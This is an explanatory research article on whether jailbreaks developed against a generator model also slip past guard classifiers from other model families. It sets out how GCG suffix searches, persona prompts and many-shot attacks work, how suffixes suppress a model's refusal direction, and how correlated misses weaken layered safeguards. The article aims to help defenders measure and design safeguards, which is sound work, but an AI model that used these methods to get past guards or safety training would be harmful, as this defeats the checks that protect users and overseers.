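# Do jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes transfer to guard models of unrelated lineages?

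## What is a guard model, and when is it unrelated to the model it protects?

A guard model, or guard, is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies run one alongside the generator, the language model that answers users, and block whatever the guard labels unsafe. The generator usually has its own safety training and refuses many harmful requests. The guard is a backup for when that training fails, especially against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safety training or its guard should prevent.

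Anyone can download guards from at least half a dozen organisations, so a builder can choose one that descends from the same model as the generator or one from an unrelated lineage. Some builders choose an unrelated guard in the hope that attacks on the generator will not transfer to it. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model it was not made for. For example, a prompt developed against Meta's Llama transfers if it also gets past a guard based on Alibaba's Qwen. An attack developed against the guard itself is called a direct attack and is a harder test for the guard.

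### What a guard reads

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, credits the Llama Guard family, which Meta introduced in December 2023, with pioneering the practice of fine-tuning a general-purpose language model (training it further) for moderation. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, explained that existing content moderation tools were inadequate because they didn't distinguish user prompts from assistant responses, each enforced one fixed policy, and they ran on small models. The Meta team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion parameters. They assembled 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, trained on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing.

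The operator's software gives Llama Guard a single prompt containing a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, a statement of whose messages to judge, and the output format. The model prints "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories on a second line. Because the verdict comes first, the software can use the probability of that first word as a score, and the operator can raise or lower the threshold.

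A prompt-side guard judges the user's message before the generator answers, and a response-side guard judges the answer before the user sees it. Llama Guard can do either job, with a small change to the part of its instruction that specifies whose messages to judge. According to Meta's model card for the current version, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, checking the prompt stops unsafe content before the generator has written anything. Checking the response gives the generator a chance to handle a bad request well by itself, so the system censors only answers that are actually unsafe. Meta adds that running both checks increases security, and that in some of its internal tests the prompt check reduced violations more than the response check did but also led to more refusals.

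A response-side guard of this kind still reads the prompt. Llama Guard's input includes the whole conversation whether it is judging the user or the model, so it receives the text of a jailbreak in both cases. When it judges the response, it also receives the harmful answer, in whatever form the generator wrote it.

Newer guards can also check text at other points. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one version that judges complete texts and another, called Stream, that scores a response piece by piece as the generator writes it. Qwen3Guard also adds a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as safe or unsafe. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on the reasoning that some generators write before they answer. Their list is fairly representative of the field in August 2026: four generations of Llama Guard,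 Google's ShieldGemma, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, WildGuard, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard.

These products do not all look for the same thing. Llama Guard's categories are kinds of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm. Qwen3Guard has such categories too, but adds one for jailbreak attempts when it classifies prompts. Llama Guard has no jailbreak category, but Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation describes a separate model trained on known attacks to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions. One guard may therefore catch a jailbreak because of its harmful subject, and another because it detects the attack technique.

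### Three ways to attack the generator

An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a request. The suffix often looks like nonsense, but the request itself can stay in plain words. The best-known method, GCG, looks for a suffix that makes the generator as likely as possible to open with an affirmative reply instead of a refusal (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025, *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*). The opening is a good target because the generator's safety behaviour is mostly concentrated in the first few words of its output, a finding that *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) takes from earlier research.

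A persona prompt wraps the request in a role or a fictional scene. It is meant to change how the generator interprets its task, so that the harmful answer looks like a line in a story or a duty of the character. More elaborate versions nest one fictional scene inside another. Chatbot users wrote many of these prompts by hand and shared them on online forums. Bassani and Sanchez attribute the prompts' success to two abilities that developers want in a chatbot, following instructions and playing roles.

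A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds the real request. The attack tries to make the generator treat compliance as the normal next step, so that it continues the pattern. Young classes this as an attack that exploits context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Each of these attacks is designed to make a model write something, whereas a guard only has to output a label. There is no obvious reason why a string that makes a cooperative opening more likely would also make the word "safe" more likely. But if a fictional frame makes a request look harmless to the generator, it could do the same to the guard.

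### The parts of a lineage

A model's lineage consists of its base weights, pretraining data, tokenizer, safety-training data and any teacher model. Two models can share some of these but not others.

Base weights, the trained network's numbers from which fine-tuning starts, are the easiest part to check because makers generally name the base model on the model card, even for small variants. For example, Meta's cards for *Llama-Guard-3-1B* and *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* each list a different size of Llama 3.2. In the table, the entries for ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, MD-Judge and NVIDIA's two Llama 2 guards follow Bassani and Sanchez, and the rest follow the makers' own cards and papers.

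| Guard | Maker | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama 2 7B |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | Meta | Llama 3 8B |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Meta | Llama 3.2 1B |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | Meta | Llama 3.2 11B |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | Llama 4 Scout, cut down |
| ShieldGemma 2B and 9B | Google | Gemma 2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 and 3.1 | IBM | Granite 3.0 and 3.1 |
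| MD-Judge | academic researchers | Mistral 7B |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, 4B and 8B | Alibaba | Qwen3, instruction-tuned |
| Llama Guard Defensive and Permissive | NVIDIA | Llama 2 7B |
| Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |

A guard's vendor is a poor guide to its lineage. All four NVIDIA guards in the table were built from Meta's weights. The card for the newest, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, lists Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base, and NVIDIA gives the same base for NemoGuard. A builder who uses either guard to protect Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is therefore using a guard derived from the model it protects, even though the two come from different vendors. Guards from the same research institute can also have different bases. According to Wu and colleagues, Ai2 built WildGuard on Mistral, while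 researchers from Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon University built PolyGuard on Qwen2.5.

Pretraining data is the general text from which the base model learned language. It is hard to compare across companies because a guard's model card typically names the base model but does not list the text it was trained on. Meta does warn, on the cards for Llama Guard 4 and earlier versions, that gaps in this data may limit the guard's judgement. All of Llama Guard 4's pretraining comes from its parent, Llama 4 Scout, which contains many specialised sub-networks. Meta deleted all of them except the one that handles every input and, with no further pretraining, trained what remained to moderate content.

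A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the pieces a model processes. Llama Guard 4 uses the same tokenizer as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, so the guard and the generator receive an adversarial string as the same sequence of tokens. A guard with another tokenizer would split the string differently, which could matter for an attack tuned token by token.

Guard models with different weights can still share safety-training data. Inan and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection released by the AI company Anthropic, had an internal Llama model answer them, and gave the pairs to Meta's in-house testers to label. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* card reports the same method for its English data, with answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama Guard 4 reused Llama Guard 3's data. Google's ShieldGemma has different weights from all of these, but Wu and colleagues also list HH-RLHF among its training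 sources.

MD-Judge is harder to classify. It is built on Mistral, so its base weights are unrelated to Llama Guard 2's, but the two guards' training data are loosely related. MD-Judge was trained on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, among other sets. Meta reports in the Llama Guard 2 model card that its own training set overlaps with the test portion of BeaverTails because both began from Anthropic's prompts. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard share a base but differ in training data. Wu and colleagues record the same Qwen3 base for both, with 1.19 million training examples for Qwen3Guard and 2.80 million, from other sources, for YuFeng-XGuard.

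Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can make one model related to another even when neither inherits the other's weights. For Qwen3Guard, several Qwen models voted on the training labels, and Qwen3-32B then served as the teacher whose judgements corrected labelling errors. The base model is also from the Qwen family. If the Qwen team had started from Mistral weights and kept the same teachers, the guard would still have learned what to classify as unsafe from labels produced by Qwen models.

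*PGuard* (2026) distinguishes external guards, which are separate models, from native guards, which derive their safety signal from the generator's own network. A native guard is related to its generator by construction, so only an external guard can be unrelated to the model it protects.

"Unrelated" is therefore a matter of degree. Llama Guard 3 protecting Llama 3.1, a pairing Meta recommends, is at the related end. Qwen3Guard protecting a Llama generator is close to the unrelated end, since its weights, tokenizer and teacher models all come from Qwen, although nobody outside the companies can say how much pretraining text the two families share. People who run Llama have probably paired it most often with Llama Guard. Bassani and Sanchez found that Meta's Llama Guard series made up 87% of all guard downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, as of February 2025.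 That count predates Qwen3Guard, and downloads do not show which generator each guard protected.

### Different models, different mistakes?

The argument for an unrelated guard is based on redundancy. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that layered safeguards are useful because if one detector misses an attack, another may catch it. They cite research on combining classifiers, which established long ago that a combination helps to the extent that its members fail on different inputs. Suppose that 10 of 100 attack prompts get a harmful answer out of the generator, and that the guard misses 10 of the 100. If the guard's misses are random, about one attack gets past both. If the guard misses the same ten that succeed against the generator, all ten get through and the guard adds no protection against these attacks. The argument for an unrelated guard is that a network with a different history should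 have different quirks from the one the attacker tuned the prompt to exploit.

Alotaibi and Ahmed complain that people who recommend stacking safeguards infer independence from how different the mechanisms look, and that the literature on language models had not measured it for any pair. They mainly study stacks of different mechanisms, such as filters, probes and a guard, rather than guards from different families. If independence needs measuring even there, the need is greater for two language models that do the same kind of job.

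There are also concrete reasons to expect shared mistakes. A guard must be good at following instructions to work, and persona prompts exploit that same ability. Guards may also share gaps in their training data. Bassani and Sanchez observe that most available guards were trained on datasets derived from HH-RLHF, and they infer that the fine-tuning data probably contained no encrypted requests. Such a gap would affect several guard families, whatever their base weights. The observation dates from 2025, however, and fits the newer guards less well, since PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard each have their own training sets of more than a million examples.

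A small experiment by Meta gives some support to this doubt. On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 2, from the Llama family, scored well below MD-Judge, from the Mistral family. When Meta also trained Llama Guard 2 on the BeaverTails data, the two had almost the same F1 scores, 0.852 and 0.849, and similar false-alarm rates. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms. The safety data therefore accounted for the gap between the two guards on that benchmark. But guards with the same average score can still make quite different individual errors, and the case for an unrelated guard depends on those errors.

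## How can one tell whether a guard and a generator fail on the same inputs?

To compare two models' individual errors, a researcher needs a record of whether each model failed on each attack. There are several ways to collect that record, suited to different questions. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions about stacked safeguards that earlier work, including a draft of their own paper, had mixed up. These questions apply to a generator and its guard if the generator's refusal training counts as a safeguard.

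### Three questions that sound alike

One method is to attack each model separately and compare which harmful requests get past each one. A researcher takes a fixed list of, say, 100 requests and runs one attack against the generator and another against the guard. The results show which requests are hard to defend against in general, but they don't show whether any one prompt would get past both models, because the two attacks may produce quite different prompts for the same request.

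In a separate test, the researcher sends exactly the same prompt to the generator and the guard and records whether each one fails. This most closely matches an attack in which someone develops a jailbreak on a downloaded copy of the generator and then tries it on a product that also has a guard.

The remaining question is what an attacker can achieve against the generator and the guard together. The attacker can keep changing the prompt until a version gets through both.

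A guard and a generator can both fail on the same request without failing on the same prompt. For example, adding a suffix to a request for a phishing email might make the generator comply but leave the request in plain words, so the guard flags it. A bland rewording of the request might get past the guard while the generator still refuses.

If separate attacks on the guard and the generator eventually succeed on nearly every request, the results vary too little to reveal a pattern of shared weakness. A fixed batch of prompts copied from a forum could still reveal a strong one, with the same 20 prompts defeating both models and the rest defeating neither.

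Neither result shows how well the combined system will hold up. Even if no prompt in a fixed batch defeats both models, an attacker who targets both at once may find one that does. Conversely, an attacker may be able to get every request past each model separately, while prompts that get past both are rare or don't exist. The models also run in sequence, so a response-side guard judges an answer that the prompt has already shaped. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of six safeguards as a whole, it let through 57% of requests, compared with the 47% predicted from separate tests.

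The most important question when choosing a guard's lineage is whether prompts from attacks on the generator also get past the guard. An unrelated guard is supposed to help against these attacks. An attacker who can optimise against the guard directly doesn't need the two models to share a weakness.

It is often unclear which situation a published attack success rate describes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. The success rates of a direct attack on one guard and a transfer attack on another measure different quantities. Their medical analogy is comparing three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. The number of attempts is also part of the quantity. A generator's attack success rate based on the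 best of ten sampled answers can't be meaningfully combined with a guard's miss rate based on checking each prompt once.

### Calculating joint failure

Each shared prompt produces two yes-or-no outcomes. Let p₁ be the share of prompts that breach the generator and p₂ the share that the guard wrongly labels safe. Let phi be the correlation between the two outcomes. It is zero if they are independent, positive if the guard tends to miss the prompts that breach the generator, and negative if it tends to catch them. The share of prompts that get past both models is then exactly:

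joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The product p₁p₂ is the share of prompts that would get through both models if they failed independently. The square root is the product of the two outcomes' standard deviations, and multiplying it by phi gives the extra share that gets through because the failures are correlated.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 harmful prompts. The generator's breach rate is 0.30 and the guard's miss rate is 0.20. If the failures were independent, 0.06 of the prompts, or 60, would get past both. The square root comes to about 0.183, so a phi of 0.5 adds about 0.092 and brings the joint failure rate to about 0.152. In whole prompts:

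| | Guard misses | Guard catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator complies | 152 | 148 | 300 |
| Generator refuses | 48 | 652 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The top row gives the conditional miss rate, which is the guard's miss rate on prompts that breached the generator. The guard missed 152 of 300, or about 0.51. Someone who had tested the guard on its own would have expected 0.20. The guard still helps, cutting the number of successful attacks from 300 to 152, but a guard with the same overall miss rate whose misses were independent of the generator's failures would have cut it to 60.

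Phi can't reach 1 in this example. The guard misses only 200 prompts, so at most 200 can get past both models. Setting the joint failure rate to 0.20 gives a maximum phi of (0.20 − 0.06) / 0.183, or about 0.76. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the general formula for the maximum as √[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))], where a is the smaller failure rate and b the larger. A phi of 0.5 is therefore about two thirds of the maximum here, but only half of it for two models with equal failure rates.

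Because of these limits, *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes that phi is not a particularly useful measure for yes-or-no events. Yang's remedy is to report phi alongside its maximum. The conditional miss rate is easier for a builder to interpret, but it combines the guard's overall weakness with how far its failures coincide with the generator's.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured phi between the errors of nine language models acting as judges. Across all pairs, phi averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The judges were assigning labels such as "contradiction" and weren't looking for jailbreaks, so these figures are only a rough guide to realistic values for a guard and a generator. In the worked example, that range would put the conditional miss rate between 0.30 and 0.57.

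Yang's own data come from a task closer to a guard's job. Several language models judged commands proposed by AI agents, including 560 that they should have blocked. Two judges from Anthropic's Claude family each missed 59 of the 560. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 6 misses, but they shared 29. When one of them missed a command, the other missed it about half the time. This overlap arose without anyone adapting the commands to fool the judges.

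The method works poorly on models that rarely fail. Phi is undefined if either model never fails and unstable if failures are rare. If an attack succeeds against a generator on only 15 of 100 requests, changing one label moves the conditional miss rate by nearly seven percentage points.

When the generator refuses, a response-side guard should label the refusal safe, so it has nothing to miss. This means p₂ and phi over all prompts are not meaningful for such a guard, but a researcher can still measure its conditional miss rate.

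### Ruling out other explanations

A high phi doesn't prove that two models share a weakness, because the attack, the requests or the scoring could also have produced it.

Automated attacks involve random choices, so a second run may succeed on different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran the same attack several times on a model with no safeguard and correlated the runs, which gave a phi of 0.62. If separate attacks on two safeguards also agree at about 0.6, the safeguards have not detectably increased the agreement. Two runs are too few to set this baseline, because in the tests on Llama 2 a third run overturned a conclusion that had seemed clear after two.

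The generator's answers vary too, since it may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, collected 20 responses to every prompt from every model. They compared the odd-numbered responses with the even-numbered ones to estimate each model's reliability, meaning how consistent its results are across repeated responses. To correct for this variation, they divided the correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.40 and both reliabilities are 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.50.

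Request difficulty is harder to deal with. Suppose that half the prompts in the worked example make blatant requests and half make subtle ones. The blatant prompts breach the generator 10% of the time and get past the guard 5% of the time, while the subtle prompts do so 50% and 35% of the time. The overall rates are still 0.30 and 0.20, and within each half the two models fail independently. Yet the difference in difficulty, with no contribution from the models' lineages, raises the joint failure rate over the whole set to 0.09, compared with the 0.06 expected under independence, and produces a phi of about 0.16.

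Software engineers met the same problem long before language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of such results is that if some inputs are hard for everyone, programs with no code in common will fail on the same ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that when AI systems check other AI systems, replacing shared components can remove only the part of the correlation that those components cause.

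Researchers have tried several ways to estimate the part due to difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a statistical model that gives each safeguard its own strength and each request a difficulty shared by all safeguards. They calculated that difficulty alone would produce most of the phi they observed on their main target. Yang scored each command's difficulty by how many judges outside the pair being compared got it wrong. Difficulty accounted for an estimated 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on which judges supplied the score and what counted as a miss. This range is too wide to determine how much shared weakness remains.

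Chang and colleagues had a more convenient set of prompts, in which 91 attack templates recur across 300 harmful requests. This let them estimate each template's strength and each request's difficulty, subtract both, and compare models on what was left. A study of guards could do the same with persona prompts.

A builder choosing between two guard lineages should correct for how hard the requests are, because a replacement guard would face the same hard requests. This correction should be left out when the goal is to estimate how many attacks will get through.

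A guard can also catch an attack for the wrong reason. A guard that flags every elaborate role-play prompt, whatever the request, will seem immune to the persona prompts that breach the generator, but it will also block people who are writing fiction. A researcher can check for this by putting safe requests, such as one for a soup recipe, into the same wrapper as the harmful ones. If the guard flags both, it is reacting to the wrapper. Flagging the safe request may be correct for a guard with a jailbreak category, such as Qwen3Guard, but for Llama Guard it would be a false alarm. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safe requests only in plain form, so their false-alarm figures can't show whether the guards were reacting to the wrapper or to the harmful request.

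Guards also differ in how cautious they are. A guard that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, whatever its lineage. A fair way to compare guards is to set their thresholds so that each flags the same share of safe inputs, perhaps 5%, and then compare misses. The choice of safe inputs matters a lot. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one detector to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and it blocked 26% of the safe prompts in a jailbreak benchmark. It is therefore better to match guards on safe prompts that resemble the attacks, including wrapped ones.

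The comparison also needs a rule for counting labels that fall between safe and unsafe. Yang's judges could refer a command to a human for review. One judge had a miss rate of 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses, and switching between these rules reversed five of the study's conclusions. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label creates the same problem.

Guards with the same false-alarm rate can still give the whole system different false-alarm rates, because a safe request fails if either the guard or the generator rejects it. The more a guard's false alarms differ from the generator's mistaken refusals, the more legitimate users the system turns away. A guard that makes different mistakes can also block more attacks, because an attack has to get past both models.

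All of these calculations depend on which answers count as breaches, and researchers usually use another language model, the grader, to classify them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared graders with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier found 97% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models found between 6% and 65%. If an attack had breached the generator 300 times, the classifier would find about 292 of them and the worst chat model only 18.

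Graders also do worse on jailbreaks than their usual validation suggests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-labelled answers to test graders and found that they were on average only slightly better than chance when attacks distorted the answers or the answers came from unfamiliar generators. Chang and colleagues had the same problem when they used WildGuard as their grader. According to its labels, models failed to refuse 53% of the time on average, but an audit lowered the figure to 28%.

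Grading errors can make a guard and a generator appear to share a weakness, or hide one they do share. If the grader labels a harmless answer a breach, a response-side guard that correctly passes the answer is wrongly charged with a miss. If the grader is itself a guard related to the one being tested, both may miss the same harmful answers. Those answers are then not counted as breaches, and the conditional miss rate comes out too low. This is a realistic concern because the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* included Llama Guard 3. A grader from a lineage outside the experiment, checked against human labels on a sample, would avoid most of the problem.

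### An experiment that would isolate lineage

Even with these controls, off-the-shelf guards differ in both base model and training data. Wu and colleagues found that guards built on Qwen generally detected unsafe content better than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. But the guards' training data also differed, and that may matter at least as much as the base model. Of the two guards built on the same Qwen3 model, the one trained on more than twice as many examples scored higher.

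To separate these influences, a researcher would test several guard families against several generator families. The researcher would fine-tune a guard from each base model on the same labelled data with the same settings, develop attacks on each generator, and score every guard on the prompts that breached each generator. The labels should come from people or from a model outside the families under test, because distillation would otherwise relate some of the guards to some of the generators. The training data must also exclude the attack prompts.

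Here is how the results might look with two families, A and B. The numbers are invented conditional miss rates.

| | Guard built on A | Guard built on B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that breached generator A | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Prompts that breached generator B | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Switching from guard A to the unrelated guard lowers the miss rate on generator A by 15 percentage points, but only 10 of those points are due to lineage. Related pairs have an average miss rate of 0.375, and unrelated pairs 0.275. The other 5 points arise because guard A is weaker by that amount on average, so a builder who tested only generator A would overestimate the effect of lineage.

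Comparing one model from each family isn't enough to tell whether family affects which inputs a model fails on, as an experiment by Chang and colleagues shows. They pretrained models on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in their random seed. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models of one billion parameters each. Across 3,212 jailbreak prompts, the weaknesses of two copies from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for two runs on the same data and 0.78 for runs on different data, so most of the drop came from starting a new run. Someone who compared one Llama model with one Qwen model might therefore attribute to family a difference that would also appear between two Llama runs.

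The experiment also suggests that "related" covers two different cases. Llama Guard 3 8B shares a pretraining run with Llama 3.1 8B, but only a family with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. If guards behave like the small generators in this experiment, pairing Llama Guard 3 8B with the 70B model may be closer to using an unrelated guard than the names suggest. That assumption is very uncertain, because the experiment included no guards and all its models had the same architecture.

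As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full crossed experiment. Chang and colleagues cover the generator side. On the guard side, *CompanionSafe* (2026) fine-tuned three models on identical data about conversations with AI companions, using the same settings and random seed. The version built on Llama Guard 3 8B reached 73.5% accuracy, against 68.3% for Qwen3 8B and 67.0% for Qwen3Guard 8B. The starting model clearly mattered, but two of the three had already been trained as guards, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether a guard's mistakes coincide with any generator's. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that they didn't change the generator while keeping the safeguards fixed, which they would have needed to do to test whether safeguards fail together because they all depend on the same generator.

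A researcher could still learn a lot by filling in the same kind of table with existing guards. Comparing each guard's results across several generators cancels out the guard's general strength, including any that comes from better training data. The result would show the overall effect of lineage, but not whether base weights, safety data or distillation caused it.

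## Why do jailbreaks transfer between models, and do they transfer less between families?

A guard from an unrelated model family is attractive only if attacks transfer less effectively between families. Most of the evidence on this comes from generators, not guards.

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, where "universal" means that a single suffix works on many requests. Meade and colleagues replied in 2024 with *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites that reply as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially when the target has had heavy safety training. Nobody seriously disputes that some jailbreaks transfer, but it is harder to predict which ones will, and between which models.

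### What the suffix search optimises

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts from a harmful request p and the opening words of a reply that agrees to it, y*. It then looks for the suffix s that maximises

log P(y* | p + s)

Here P is the probability that the attacked model gives to those opening words after reading the request followed by the suffix. A model writes one token at a time, so the log probability of the whole opening is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) presents the objective in this form. The search uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, so the attacker needs the model's weights.

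The formula includes only one model, so the search doesn't optimize for success on any other model, and any transfer is a by-product. An attacker can't compute a closed model's gradients, so they make the suffix on an open model, known as a surrogate, and hope it also works on the closed one.

### Suffixes that suppress refusal

One explanation for this by-product is that the search finds a general way to suppress refusal. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in several open models depends largely on a single direction in their activations, which are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads. To find this refusal direction, a researcher records the activations at the last token of many harmful and many harmless prompts, then calculates:

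refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Removing this direction from a model's activations makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether the refusal direction predicts which suffixes transfer. They made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tried each model's 10,000 suffixes on the 99 questions each suffix was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between questions on the same model.

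For each combination, they measured how far the suffix moved the model away from refusal. Let a prompt's refusal score be the dot product of its activations with the refusal direction. Then:

suffix push = refusal score of the request alone − refusal score of the request with the suffix

The push is the amount by which the suffix lowers a request's score, so a request that scores 8 alone and 3 with the suffix has a push of 5. The push was the strongest predictor of success on all four models among the measures that Ball and colleagues tested one at a time. A push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2.

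Other measures predicted success less consistently. When the researchers combined the predictors, requests with a higher refusal score before any suffix were harder to jailbreak on Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2, but the score had no clear effect on Llama 3.2. Suffixes that moved the activations further at right angles to the refusal direction succeeded more often on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less often on Vicuna and Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original question and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success, so a suffix made for a question about fraud is not much more likely to work on another question about fraud than on one about weapons.

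A model that has moved away from refusal should refuse less, so a correlation between push and success is not very surprising. Ball and colleagues therefore also changed the search to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best version raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. This is evidence that the push contributes to success, but the gain was only 0.7 percentage points.

The study's main test between models used only Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes transferred better from Llama to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama, which Ball and colleagues describe as better transfer from the more strongly aligned model to the less aligned one. The push predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but the other direction had too few successes to identify any predictor. The transfer rate for a pair of families can therefore depend heavily on which family the attacker starts from.

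None of this explains why a suffix found using one model's gradients would push a different model away from its own refusal direction. This presumably requires the two models to process the suffix and the request in similar ways.

### Similar models share jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 attack inputs. The methods included persona prompts, ready-made suffixes, persuasion and encoded text, so the study covers much more than GCG.

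Each model answered each input ten times, and a grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful they were. The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score, and counted it as a success if its best answer scored at least 0.5. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1, so a single answer could have made the same jailbreak look useless or perfect.

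To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations of each model at a layer about 80% of the way through the network. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. They then compared the two models' lists:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model

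Suppose two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt. Together they have 150 different neighbours per prompt, so their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure works for models of different sizes because it compares which prompts are close together rather than the activations' values. Using harmless prompts keeps it from simply detecting that two models refuse the same things.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target model was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen one that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. They calculated AUROC for all 380 combinations of source and target and averaged the two directions for each pair.

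In this sample, jailbreaks never transferred weakly between very similar models, but they transferred strongly between some dissimilar ones. A developer who avoids pairing similar models therefore removes one reliable source of shared weakness, but the pair may still share many jailbreaks. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relationship was much closer to linear, with transfer rising as similarity rose.

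However, AUROC depends on how the jailbreaks rank, not on how often they succeed, so a target that only 1% of them break can still have a high score if those were the strongest on the source. Shared difficulty may also explain some of the strong transfer between dissimilar models, because this AUROC includes the general strength of each of the 33 methods. Chang and colleagues subtracted that strength in their own comparison.

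### Distillation makes unrelated models more alike

A correlation across 20 models doesn't show whether similarity itself increases transfer. To test this, Angell and colleagues made models from different families more similar by training a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The student never saw the teacher's response to a harmful request or a jailbreak.

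They did this for three pairs: Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B. Similarity rose most in the Gemma pair, from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the two models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, on average, to sharing about 59. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, because the researchers rarely saw a similarity above 0.5 between any two of the original 20 models.

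Transfer to the teacher also rose after distillation. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student after distillation worked better against the teacher than those that were strong before it. This was true for all three pairs, at every cut-off the researchers used to define a strong jailbreak. It was also true for new GCG suffixes that they made on the distilled students. The teacher had not changed, so the difference must come from which jailbreaks worked on the student.

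Transfer did not rise exactly in step with similarity, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. The experiment covered only three pairs and one training set-up. A stricter test would also distil the student from a third model, to check that transfer to the original target rises only when that target is the teacher.

Still, this is the best evidence that distillation is part of lineage. Training the Qwen student on Gemma's answers made it a better surrogate for attacking Gemma, even though it kept Qwen's architecture and tokenizer. A model card that listed only its base model would not reveal the connection. Distilling one Llama model into another had almost no effect on similarity, possibly because small models in a family often already learn from larger ones or train on the same data.

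Angell and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on the generator's safety training. They recommend external classifiers but did not test whether their jailbreaks got past any classifier.

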